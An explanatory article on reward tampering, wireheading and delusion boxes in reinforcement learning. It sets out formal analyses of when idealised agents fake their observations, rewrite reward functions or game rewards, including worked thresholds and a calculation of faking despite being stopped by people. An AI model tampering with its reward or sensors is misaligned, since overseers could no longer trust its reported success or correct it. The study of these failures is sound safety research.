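# Reward tampering and wireheading through simulated or manipulated observations

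## Observations, rewards and what counts as tampering

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent raises its own reward by interfering with the process that produces the reward, instead of by doing the task its designers intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination and learns its position from a GPS receiver. The car discovers a fault in the receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. It has broken the link between its actual position and the position the receiver reports, while leaving unchanged the rule that rewards arrival, which was sound.

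Any agent whose reward depends on what it observes can, at least in principle, score well by changing the world or by changing what it sees. Whether it would fake its observations depends on how it is built and on what it would have to give up to do so.

### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward, largely by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this process as a series of time steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. The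 agent tries to make its rewards large over time.

Adding up reward over time usually involves discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 now, and a reward of 1 at every step, starting now and continuing forever, adds up to 100 instead of growing without limit. Tampering often takes time to set up, so an agent that discounts steeply may find that the later reward doesn't justify the preparation.

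The state is the condition of the environment at one step. For a robot vacuum cleaner it might be enough to list the positions of dirt and furniture. For an agent at large in the world, Everitt and colleagues suggest, the state may have to be that of the entire universe as physicists conceive of it. The simplest models let the agent see the state directly. Real agents seldom do, and the standard model for their situation, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), puts a step in between:

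state → observation → reward

For the car, the state includes its true position, the observation is the GPS reading, and the reward function is the program that converts the reading into a number. More generally, the reward function may take the whole history as input. Something can go wrong at each arrow. The arrow from state to observation depends on the condition of the sensors and whatever is in front of them, and the arrow from observation to reward depends on the reward function's code. An agent's actions may affect either.

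The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if someone correctly measured its success at the task. If a car sits in its depot while the receiver reports that it is at the station, its observed reward is 1 and its intended reward is 0. Its learning algorithm uses only the observed reward.

### Two rankings of the same futures

Suppose the car must choose between two futures. In one, it drives to the station, but a faulty receiver keeps reporting that it is at the depot. In the other, it stays at the depot and the receiver reports that it is at the station. An observation-valuing agent ranks futures by the observations it would receive in them, so it stays at the depot. A world-valuing agent ranks futures by what it now believes would be true in them, so it drives to the station, even though no reading will ever confirm that it arrived.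 It rejects the plan to exploit the fault because it now believes that plan would leave it at the depot. What it might believe after being deceived does not affect the ranking.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the contrast as two formulas for a single choice of action *a*. Let B(*s*|*a*) be the agent's probability that the action leads to state *s*, and B(*r*|*s*) its probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. An agent that maximises reward assigns the action the value

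V(*a*) = Σ B(*s*|*a*) · B(*r*|*s*) · *r*, summed over all states and rewards,

whereas an agent with a utility function *u* defined on states assigns it

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s*|*a*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all states.

The lower formula no longer contains the received reward *r*. As an invented example, suppose that driving gets the car to the station 95% of the time and always gives accurate readings, while the exploit always produces the reading "station". Both cars value driving at 0.95, but the reward-maximising car values the exploit at 1 and the other car values it at 0. Before the fault appears, both cars drive, so it may be impossible to tell them apart by their behaviour. Everitt and Hutter compare the disagreement to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person the most pleasant delusions in exchange for giving up any part in the real world. Their reward agent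 would enter the machine, but their utility agent would not.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey called agents that value observations "observation-utility maximizers". Everitt and colleagues apply the term to every agent that optimises a reward function defined on histories. This class is broad because a history contains the agent's own actions as well as its observations. Such a reward function could in principle withhold reward from a car that has triggered the receiver fault, however good the latest reading looks. An agent that values only its history therefore need not fake its observations. It will fake them if the reward function rewards doing so, as it does when reward depends only on the most recent reading.

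### Wireheading

The older name for much of this is wireheading, which goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that electric current to certain regions of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the discovery began with a rat in an open field. Olds pressed a hand-held button to give the rat quarter-second bursts of current, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. In later tests rats could work the switch themselves, and Everitt and colleagues recall that the rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

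Writers on AI agree that wireheading is modelled on the rat with a wire in its brain, but they disagree on what corresponds to the wire in an AI agent. Some use the term broadly enough to include tampering with sensors. Everitt and Hutter apply it to a chess program that modifies its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, refers to an agent that takes control of its "reward signal and/or sensors". Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends the broad use by arguing that a device that falsifies an agent's input raises the agent's observed reward in the same way that the rat's lever raises its reward through a current.

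In its narrow sense, wireheading excludes tampering with the sensors. By 2018, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter were listing wireheading and delusion boxes as separate problems. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues noted that others had used the word for problems similar to reward tampering in general, but when discussing reward function tampering they applied it to interference with the reward function's code or output. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong defines the term without regard to where the interference occurs. He considers a property of the world that people want to optimise and a system that measures it, and says that an AI wireheads if it takes control of the measuring system instead of optimising the property. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it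 as manipulation of the measurement process, which again includes the sensors. All of these uses involve an agent taking control of its own reward signal, but they differ on whether faking a camera image counts.

### Three routes to unearned reward

The more recent vocabulary sorts cases by the part of the chain that the agent interferes with.

| | What the agent alters | What it leaves intact | Example |
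|---|---|---|---|
| Input tampering | The relation between the facts and the observations fed to the reward function | The reward function | The car exploits its GPS fault |
| Reward function tampering | The reward function, its output, or the feedback that trains it | The relation between facts and observations | A game-playing agent rewrites its score in memory |
| Reward gaming | Only the world, in a way that the reward function scores too highly | The reward function and its inputs | An agent drops a key again and again because each pick-up pays |

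Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function initially has the wrong weights and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the weights. Two floor tiles also switch the weights for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then collects everything it can push. Its observations are accurate, and it can tell rocks from diamonds. Leike and colleagues give a less artificial example, the video game Super Mario World, where a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A capable agent could in theory use this to program itself a higher score.

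Reward gaming requires no such access. The key example is "farming", from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a study of agents in simulated mazes. The pick-ups are real and the reward function counts them correctly, but its designer chose to reward pick-ups without limiting repeats. Leike and colleagues describe another instance, with a reward function learned from human feedback on Atari games. Once its trainers stopped updating that function, a new agent trained on it earned ever more of the predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed.

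Separating these routes is useful in practice because they need different fixes. A better reward function would, in principle, end reward gaming, but it does little against an agent that can overwrite the function. Leike and colleagues expect designers to need stronger software and hardware for that problem. A better rule for rewarding the car's arrival would also help little if its only input were the false GPS reading.

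The line between gaming and input tampering is less clear than it appears in the table. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which a bad input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. Leike and colleagues classify it as gaming when an agent arranges objects in the world into a pattern that a learned reward function evaluates incorrectly. That seems right if the camera shows the objects accurately and the error occurs in the reward function. If the arrangement hides relevant facts from the camera, the classification is much less clear, and settling it requires a sharper definition of input tampering.

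### The definition and its hard cases

Everitt and colleagues define input tampering in terms of the relation that a reward function presupposes between the task-relevant features of the state and the observations it receives. Some variation in that relation is harmless, but an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation beyond its intended range of variation. To identify the relation at a given moment, they suggest (loosely, in a footnote) considering what would happen to the input if someone intervened on the task-relevant fact. For example, if someone towed the car to the next town, a working receiver would report the next town, but the exploited receiver would still report the station.

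When a robot turns its camera away from the goal area, a diamond placed there no longer affects the image. This changes the relation between the facts and the robot's input, but Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering, because designers expect a robot to look around and the change falls within the range they intended. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt could spend the day facing a clean wall. This is tampering if its designers assumed the camera would sweep the room, but if they allowed for every camera angle, the robot is gaming a badly chosen reward function.

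In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. To maximize observed reward, the agent tampers with its input by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds, then walks to the goal area.

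The case of an agent that puts a picture of a diamond in front of its camera also explains why the definition refers to task-relevant facts and not to the full physical state. The picture is now part of the physical state, and the camera reports that state as faithfully as before. A definition based on the full state would therefore not cover this case, even though the camera's reports no longer track the number of diamonds in the goal area. Africa and Ting's formal criterion has the same problem. They call an action task-focused if it influences the observation only through the state it brings about, and they place wireheading among the remaining actions. This works if the state description leaves out details such as tape on the lens. If the description includes every physical detail, taping over the lens is an ordinary change of state and counts as task-focused.

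Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper, from 2017 work by Christiano and co-authors, that learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. They class this as reward hacking, their broader category, and distinguish it from wireheading. Under the definition above, it looks more like input tampering, because the task depends on whether the gripper holds the object, and from that angle the image would look much the same either way. But nobody touched the camera, and the arm moves through the picture in normal operation. Whether it counts as input tampering depends on whether the intended range included views in which the arm hides the gap, and the designers had probably never considered this.

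Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality headsets as a real example of tampering, because people build them partly to fool their own reward systems into registering more interesting surroundings. A headset does break the usual relation between a person's surroundings and what the person sees. But humans have no designer who set an intended range, and a surgeon who practises an operation in a headset is using it as intended. Armstrong's remark that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder" applies here, since someone who really wants to maximise the measurement succeeds by doing so.

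Metoyer gave maze agents three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors, each with a level *h* between 0 and 1. The total drive D is the sum of the squares of the levels, and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Every need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. One extra action sets all three levels to zero, which gives the agent a reward of 0.75 if it uses the action at the beginning. Metoyer classes this as input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the action changes the need levels that the reward function takes as input without changing the function itself. The classification holds only if the needs serve as a record of what the agent has done in the maze, which was evidently their purpose. Otherwise, one could object that the function's input is accurate, since the needs really are at zero.

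Whether each of these cases counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended, so an observer who knew only the physics of the situation could not tell. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true of reward function tampering, which depends on someone having designated part of the environment as the reward function.

How an action is classified doesn't matter to an agent that maximises observed reward, but losing information can. If the agent and its reward function share one camera, putting tape on the lens deprives the agent of information it may need to earn further reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and keep its own view clear, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive to tamper is then stronger. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite every observation before receiving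 it, is an extreme case of the shared camera, because the agent gains complete control of its input but may no longer observe anything else.

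## Which kinds of agent would fake their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which of four idealised agents would use the delusion box. All four are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, and they differ only in what they value and which future steps count for them. Three of them use the box to fake their observations, while the fourth, which seeks knowledge, mostly leaves it alone.

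### AIXI

AIXI assumes only that some computer program could reproduce its environment's behaviour. It does not know which program, so it considers all of them. Each candidate takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2^−*n*, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. It discards any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed, and predicts the future by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

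To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation that might follow, every action it could take in response, and so on to the end of its planning horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. No computer can run this procedure exactly. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. Such a model is useful here because its computing power is unlimited, so if the agent fakes its observations, the cause is not a failure to work out the consequences.

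### The box and its four users

Ring and Orseau generalise AIXI by replacing reward with a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to any history *h*. A horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) determines how much the utility at step *k* counts for an agent that is deciding at step *t*. The agent's prior beliefs about its environment, ρ, may be AIXI's weights or something else. The value of a history is

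*v*(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *u*(*h*) + the largest *v*(*ha*) over all actions *a*,

where |*h*| is the number of steps in the history. The value of taking action *a* after that history is

*v*(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o*|*ha*) · *v*(*hao*), summed over all observations *o*.

The agent alternates between the two formulas. It averages over what it might observe next, adds the utility of the resulting history, looks for the best action from there, and repeats. The state of the world appears in neither formula, so it affects the agent's choice only through the observations the agent expects.

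The delusion box sits between the agent and an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense. At each step the inner environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the box applies a function *d* to it, so the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). The agent writes *d*, because each of its actions consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program that computes *d*. At the start the program passes every observation on unchanged. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program, so the world can't respond directly to the faking.

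The box represents any shortcut by which an agent could control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Everitt and Hutter later used a narrower version, a "self-delusion function" that changes only the reward. In their model, this function is part of the state of the world, and an agent alters it physically, for example by modifying its reward sensor, rather than by submitting a program directly.

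Ring and Orseau define their four agents as follows.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, all equally |
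| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(*h*), the negative of the history's prior probability | Only the step that lies *m* steps ahead |

### Seeking reward

The reward seeker, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can write a program that replaces the reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it should depends on how confident it is that the box exists, because without a box the same action might achieve nothing or do harm.

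Let P(DB) be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let *r* be the mean reward per step that it expects if it does not use the box. Ring and Orseau compare the two options under assumptions that count against the box. If the agent tries to use the box, it receives 1 per step if the box exists, and they assume that it might receive nothing otherwise. The value of trying is therefore at least P(DB). If the agent doesn't try, it receives *r* per step if the box exists, and they assume that it might receive the maximum of 1 otherwise. The value of not trying is therefore at most P(DB) · *r* + (1 − P(DB)). Trying is certainly better when

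P(DB) > P(DB) · *r* + 1 − P(DB).

Moving the terms with P(DB) to the left gives P(DB) · (2 − *r*) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once P(DB) exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that averages 0.9 has less to gain, so it will use the box only once P(DB) exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

These thresholds are upper limits: Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent starts using the box no later than this, and it may well start earlier. Suppose that sending a program to a box that isn't there has no effect. The agent then earns *r* in worlds without a box, whichever option it chooses. If *r* is below 1, it earns more than *r* by faking in worlds with a box, so any probability above zero that the box exists makes the attempt worthwhile.

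A reward seeker that fakes its inputs loses little information, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave its camera images and everything else unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. These abilities matter when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward seeker then acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

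### Seeking a goal

Ring and Orseau define the goal seeker's goal as a function of its observations alone, so it is not a world-valuing agent, even though a goal is normally something to bring about in the world. If the goal is to reach a mountain hut, the agent achieves it, by this definition, when it receives the sequence of images that its designers specified as evidence of arrival. It can have the box produce those images while it stands in the valley.

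This agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Let *f* be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and let *n* be the number of actions that it takes to get those observations honestly. Faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−*f*, and the honest route is worth at most 2^−*n*. The agent will use the box once

P(DB) > 2^(*f* − *n*).

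Suppose the walk to the hut takes eight steps, but five images would show it. The faked arrival has a value of 1/32 if the box works, and the real arrival has a value of 1/256. The agent will fake its arrival if it gives the box a probability above 2^(5 − 8) = 1/8, so it may do this even if it thinks the box is fairly unlikely to exist.

The box therefore appeals to the goal seeker because it saves time. If the honest route is as short as the faked one, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason under this argument to use the box. If the honest route takes 20 steps, the threshold falls to 2^−15, or about 1 in 33,000. It falls this far largely because of the steep discounting in Ring and Orseau's definition. If each step of delay instead reduced the value by 1%, the threshold for the eight-step walk would be 0.99³, or about 0.97.

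Unlike the reward seeker, the goal seeker usually has to replace its whole observation, so it can't see the valley while the box is showing it the hut.

### Seeking correct predictions

At each step, the prediction seeker predicts the observation that is most probable under ρ, given its history, and scores 1 if that observation occurs. It can raise its score by studying the world closely, but also by making its observations easier to predict.

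Ring and Orseau use a result about how many mistakes a predictor makes while it learns to show when the agent would fake its inputs. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the candidate environments by weight, so a predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors before it learns an environment *q* with starting weight ρ(*q*). If the true environment started with a weight of 2^−1000, the agent can expect about 1,000 errors.

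The agent can discover the box without learning the whole environment, because many candidate environments contain a box and their combined weight exceeds that of the true one. If that combined weight starts at 2^−20, to continue the invented example, the agent will be convinced that it has a box after about 20 errors. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros, and so avoids most of the other 980 errors.

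The agent now predicts its own input perfectly, but it has stopped improving its outer accuracy, which is how well it predicts the world beyond the box. The calculation also suggests that its gain is limited in a world that follows a fixed deterministic program. An honest predictor in that world would eventually stop making errors too, so faking can save the agent only the errors it had yet to make. The incentive to fake is strongest when the world is complicated and the agent has barely begun to learn it, which is also when more observation would teach it the most.

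### Seeking knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or reward because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau give the delusion box to a version of this agent with the utility function −ρ(*h*). The prior probability of a history, ρ(*h*), is the total weight of the candidate environments that could have produced it. The agent therefore gains utility from observations that rule out as many candidates as possible.

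An invented example shows why the box is of little use to a knowledge seeker. Suppose the agent knows it has a box, and four equally likely candidates remain for the inner environment, which predict that the next two observations will be 00, 01, 10 and 11 respectively. If the agent lets the real observations through, three candidates are ruled out and ρ(*h*) falls to a quarter of its previous value. If it programs the box to output 00, all four remain, because each implies that a box with this program will output 00, so the knowledge seeker lets the real observations through. A prediction seeker would expect to predict one of the two observations correctly if it let them through and both if it faked them, so it would use the box.

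Ring and Orseau make the same point in general terms. A faked observation can help establish that a box exists, but it cannot reduce ρ(*h*) below the combined weight of all the environments with a box. To narrow these down further, the agent needs information from the inner environment. They conclude that the agent will not use the box "consistently", which leaves room for occasional use, such as to test how the box works. They also suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, since the real world offers many opportunities for self-deception.

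### Weak points in the argument

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The algebra behind the two thresholds is sound if one accepts the bounds it uses. The result for the knowledge seeker is less secure because it strictly applies only to an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, although that agent's utility still depends on the prior ρ. Ring and Orseau expect the version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

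A larger gap is that the argument does not explain how the agent finds the box. At the start, the agent does not know that part of each action is a program for changing its input. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument needs. AIXI is not guaranteed to do so. Aslanides and colleagues point out that it does not explore enough in general and can perform poorly if it starts with a bad prior. A reward seeker that earns 0.9 per step and considers unfamiliar actions risky may never try the one that would reveal the box.

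This obstacle is not much of a safeguard, because better exploration removes it. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that interrupts its pursuit of reward with bursts of exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from them. BayesExp is "weakly asymptotically optimal", meaning that the average gap between its expected reward and the best achievable expected reward shrinks to zero over time. In a world with a delusion box, the best achievable reward is the maximum at every step. Unless the inner environment gives just as much reward, an agent that keeps driving to the station when it could fake its arrival performs badly by this standard, and an agent that meets the standard must end up using the box nearly all the time.

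Better learning doesn't help either. Hibbard observes that Ring and Orseau's arguments work for any prior ρ, however the agent computes its predictions. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial, would offer no protection. Such a proof would show only that the change increases utility, and using the box does increase utility as these agents define it.

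The arguments about the reward seeker and the goal seeker depend on the assumption that utility comes from observations alone. In his reply, Hibbard drops this assumption and computes utility from a model of the world that the agent learns from both its observations and its actions.

### Knowledge seeking in a world with noise

The knowledge seeker's resistance to the box also depends on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, an assumption Hibbard (2014) makes explicit in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Ring and Orseau's box meets this condition because it runs an ordinary deterministic program. If someone adds a hardware random number generator, the agent can fill its input with random bits. Each bit halves ρ(*h*) on average, so after 20 bits the history is about a million times less probable. A real environment with any regularity reduces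 ρ(*h*) more slowly, so the agent would do better by watching the noise.

The trouble is that an observation can be improbable for two different reasons, which Aslanides and colleagues separate in the formula for the agent's predictions. The probability that the agent assigns to an observation *e* is

ξ(*e*) = Σ *w*(ν) · ν(*e*), summed over all candidate environments ν,

where *w*(ν) is the agent's confidence in a candidate and ν(*e*) is the probability that this candidate gives to the observation. If every candidate is deterministic, ν(*e*) is always 0 or 1. An observation that the agent was unsure about must then rule out some of the candidates. If candidates can be random, the agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to predict the next observation. A utility function that rewards improbable observations, such as −ξ or −log ξ, does not distinguish ignorance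 from noise. It can fail in this way without any delusion box, and simulated agents with such utilities do get stuck watching a source of random images.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, redefined knowledge seeking to deal with this problem. Their agent, KL-KSA, gets its utility from information gain, which is the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

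*u* = Ent(*w* before the observation) − Ent(*w* after the observation).

Ent is entropy, which measures how widely the agent's confidence is spread over the candidates. With two equally likely candidates, the entropy is one bit. Suppose a lamp is on under one candidate and off under the other. If the agent looks at the lamp, it learns which candidate is true and gains one bit. If it instead watches a coin that is fair under both candidates, its confidence in each stays at one half and it gains nothing. An agent with the utility −log ξ would also receive one bit for the lamp, but it would receive another bit for every toss of the coin.

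A box that outputs fair random bits is like the coin. An agent that is initially unsure whether the box is fair can learn something from watching it, but this information gain runs out. KL-KSA therefore has no lasting reason to fill its input with constant or random observations, and the condition about randomness is no longer needed.

An agent with this utility has no reason to avoid evidence against what it already believes, because the expected information gain, averaged over the observations it thinks it might make, is never negative. The gain from a particular observation can still be negative. For example, if the agent is 90% sure of one of two candidates, its entropy is about 0.47 bits, and evidence that reduces its confidence to 50% raises the entropy to one bit.

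Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Ring and Orseau's box is not such a trap, because the agent can reprogram it at every step. A device that permanently fixed the agent's input would be one, because the agent could never learn anything from its observations again.

The knowledge seeker is still not an obvious choice for practical use, because its only task is learning and an engineer cannot ask it to drive a passenger to the station. Hibbard also objects that it remains prone to unintended instrumental actions, which are harmful things an agent does because they help it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible could find other people's resources useful. Hibbard does see a limited role for its utility function in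 making an agent learn about its environment during a training period, before the agent switches to the utility function its designers want.

### Utility functions over whole histories

Ring and Orseau's formulas already allow utility to depend on any feature of the history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this earlier work hinted at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and they supply the missing mathematics. Their version of AIXI does not need rewards. It maximises the expected value of a utility function on complete histories, finite or infinite.

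The main difficulty is that some of AIXI's candidate programs stop producing output after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, a candidate might assign a probability of 1/2 to the history so far, but only 1/4 and 1/8 to its two possible continuations, leaving 1/8 unaccounted for.

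On one interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, meaning that its interaction with the environment ends. Its designers must then decide what value to give a history that is cut short. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment where one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the first action has a value of 1, while always choosing the second has a value of only 2/3. They consider it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent can then value an action by assuming the worst about what it doesn't know. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this pessimistic rule gives the same values as AIXI's standard formula.

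Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In their example without continuity, an agent can press a button at any step and receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first does so at step *t*. No policy is best, because waiting one more step always increases the reward but never pressing the button earns nothing.

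The theory now clearly covers utility functions that depend on the agent's own actions, so designers could subtract utility for every step at which the agent programs the delusion box to fake an observation. If later penalties are discounted so that their sum stays finite, the penalty term is continuous and the existence proof can cover it. A rule that gives a utility of 1 for never using the box and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because no finite period without use rules out later use. The proof therefore does not cover that rule, although an agent could satisfy it by never using the box.

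Such penalties work only if the designers know which actions program the box. Ring and Orseau's model labels these actions, but in an unfamiliar environment almost any sequence of movements might affect the sensors. AIXI in its original form, which maximises the sum of its discounted rewards, still belongs to Wyeth and Hutter's wider class and still has the same reason to use the box.

The extension also doesn't give the agent any access to the world except through its history. Suppose a car reaches the station in one world, and in another it only receives readings showing that it has arrived. If its actions and observations are the same in both worlds, any utility function on histories assigns both worlds the same utility, so it cannot rank the real arrival above the false one.

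## When a better experience outweighs a less accurate view of the world

An agent that enters a simple simulation usually loses some accuracy about the outside world in exchange for observations that are easy to predict. It may predict every observation and still be unable to tell whether its building is on fire.

An observation-valuing agent wants an accurate view of the outside world only as a means to better observations. It has to understand the world well enough to find the box and keep it running. Other facts are useful only if they could change what the agent does, and thereby what it observes. A smoke alarm is useful because the agent could leave the building or put the fire out, but an accurate map of a country it will never visit is of no use to it. Whether such an agent trades accuracy for better observations therefore depends on how much information it loses by faking them and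 what it could have done with that information.

### What the agent stops seeing

An agent that fakes only its reward, as in Everitt and Hutter's model, can lose almost no accuracy in its view of the world. A chess program that always receives a reward of 1 could still use a camera to see the board and anyone who came to repair its reward sensor. It could no longer use its reward to judge whether it was winning, but it wouldn't need to know that to get reward, since the reward would be 1 either way.

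An agent that must replace its whole observation loses more information, but how much this matters depends on its surroundings. When the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world covers its four visible tiles with fake diamonds, going blind has no downside, because the layout is simple, objects move only when the agent pushes them, and nothing in the grid can harm it. It could also regain its sight by trying to add a fifth fake, which removes all the others. A robot that covered its view this way on a busy street would soon have an accident.

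If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's image without losing its own view of the world. Everitt and colleagues represent the difference between shared and separate observations in a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it may affect. When the agent and the reward function share an observation, one path runs from the agent's action through a distorted observation to a higher reward. Another runs from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to keep the observation informative. With separate cameras, the agent doesn't use the reward function's image to choose its actions, so only the incentive to distort that image remains.

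The diagram cannot show which incentive outweighs the other when both are present, because that comparison requires numbers. Everitt and colleagues explain that the diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, since an arrow allows an effect without guaranteeing it.

### When faking costs nothing

Africa and Ting prove a lemma for agents whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the latest observation. It compares manipulation with task-focused actions, which affect the observation only through the resulting state, under three assumptions:

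- Some manipulating action *w* always gives an expected observed reward of 1, whatever state it leads to.
- No task-focused action gives an expected observed reward above *r*, where *r* is less than 1.
- The agent can take *w* in every state.

By the lemma, *w* is then better than any task-focused action in every state and for every discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1.

To prove this, consider an agent that takes *w* at every step. Its total discounted reward is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No reward exceeds 1, so this is the optimal value in every state. If the agent instead takes a task-focused action first and acts optimally afterwards, it receives at most *r* immediately and at most γ/(1 − γ) in discounted later rewards. Taking *w* first gives 1 immediately and γ/(1 − γ) later, which is better by at least 1 − *r*, a positive amount.

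With *r* = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, manipulating is worth 100 and a task-focused action is worth at most 99.6. The gap is small because the agent can return to manipulating after one step. If it took only task-focused actions, it would get at most 60.

The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that *w* is always available and always earns the maximum reward. This rules out anything that could stop the agent from manipulating its reward, such as someone repairing the sensor or cutting the power. The agent then has no use for anything it might see, so it loses nothing by going blind.

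These conditions fit the case Africa and Ting test next, a language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself. The model can give itself full marks in every round and still read its prompts. The conditions fit a robot that tapes over its only camera much less well, because something it can no longer see may end its rewards.

### Putting a price on blindness

In a hypothetical example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can enter a simulation that gives it a reward of 1 at every step, while the world outside gives it 0.6. At each step outside, there is a 0.001 probability that something, such as a fire or a person with access to its power supply, permanently stops the agent, ending its rewards. Inside the simulation, the agent can't see such dangers coming, so the probability *q* of being stopped at each step may be higher.

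A reward *R* at every step, with a probability *q* of being ended between one step and the next, is worth

*R* + *R* · γ(1 − *q*) + *R* · γ²(1 − *q*)² + … = *R*/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

For the world outside, this comes to 0.6/(1 − 0.99 · 0.999), or about 54.6. The value of the simulation depends on *q*:

| Risk per step inside | Value inside | Value outside | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 54.6 | Enter |
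| 0.005 | 66.9 | 54.6 | Enter |
| 0.0084 | 54.6 | 54.6 | About equal |
| 0.02 | 33.6 | 54.6 | Stay outside |

The agent accepts a simulation that is eight times as dangerous as the outside world but refuses one that is 20 times as dangerous, even though every step inside would still give it more reward than a step outside.

The top row covers an agent that fakes only its reward signal, or only the image from the reward function's separate camera. It can still watch for danger as well as before, so its risk stays at 0.001 and it chooses to fake. If faking doesn't raise the risk, the higher reward makes faking the better choice at any discount factor, much as in Africa and Ting's lemma.

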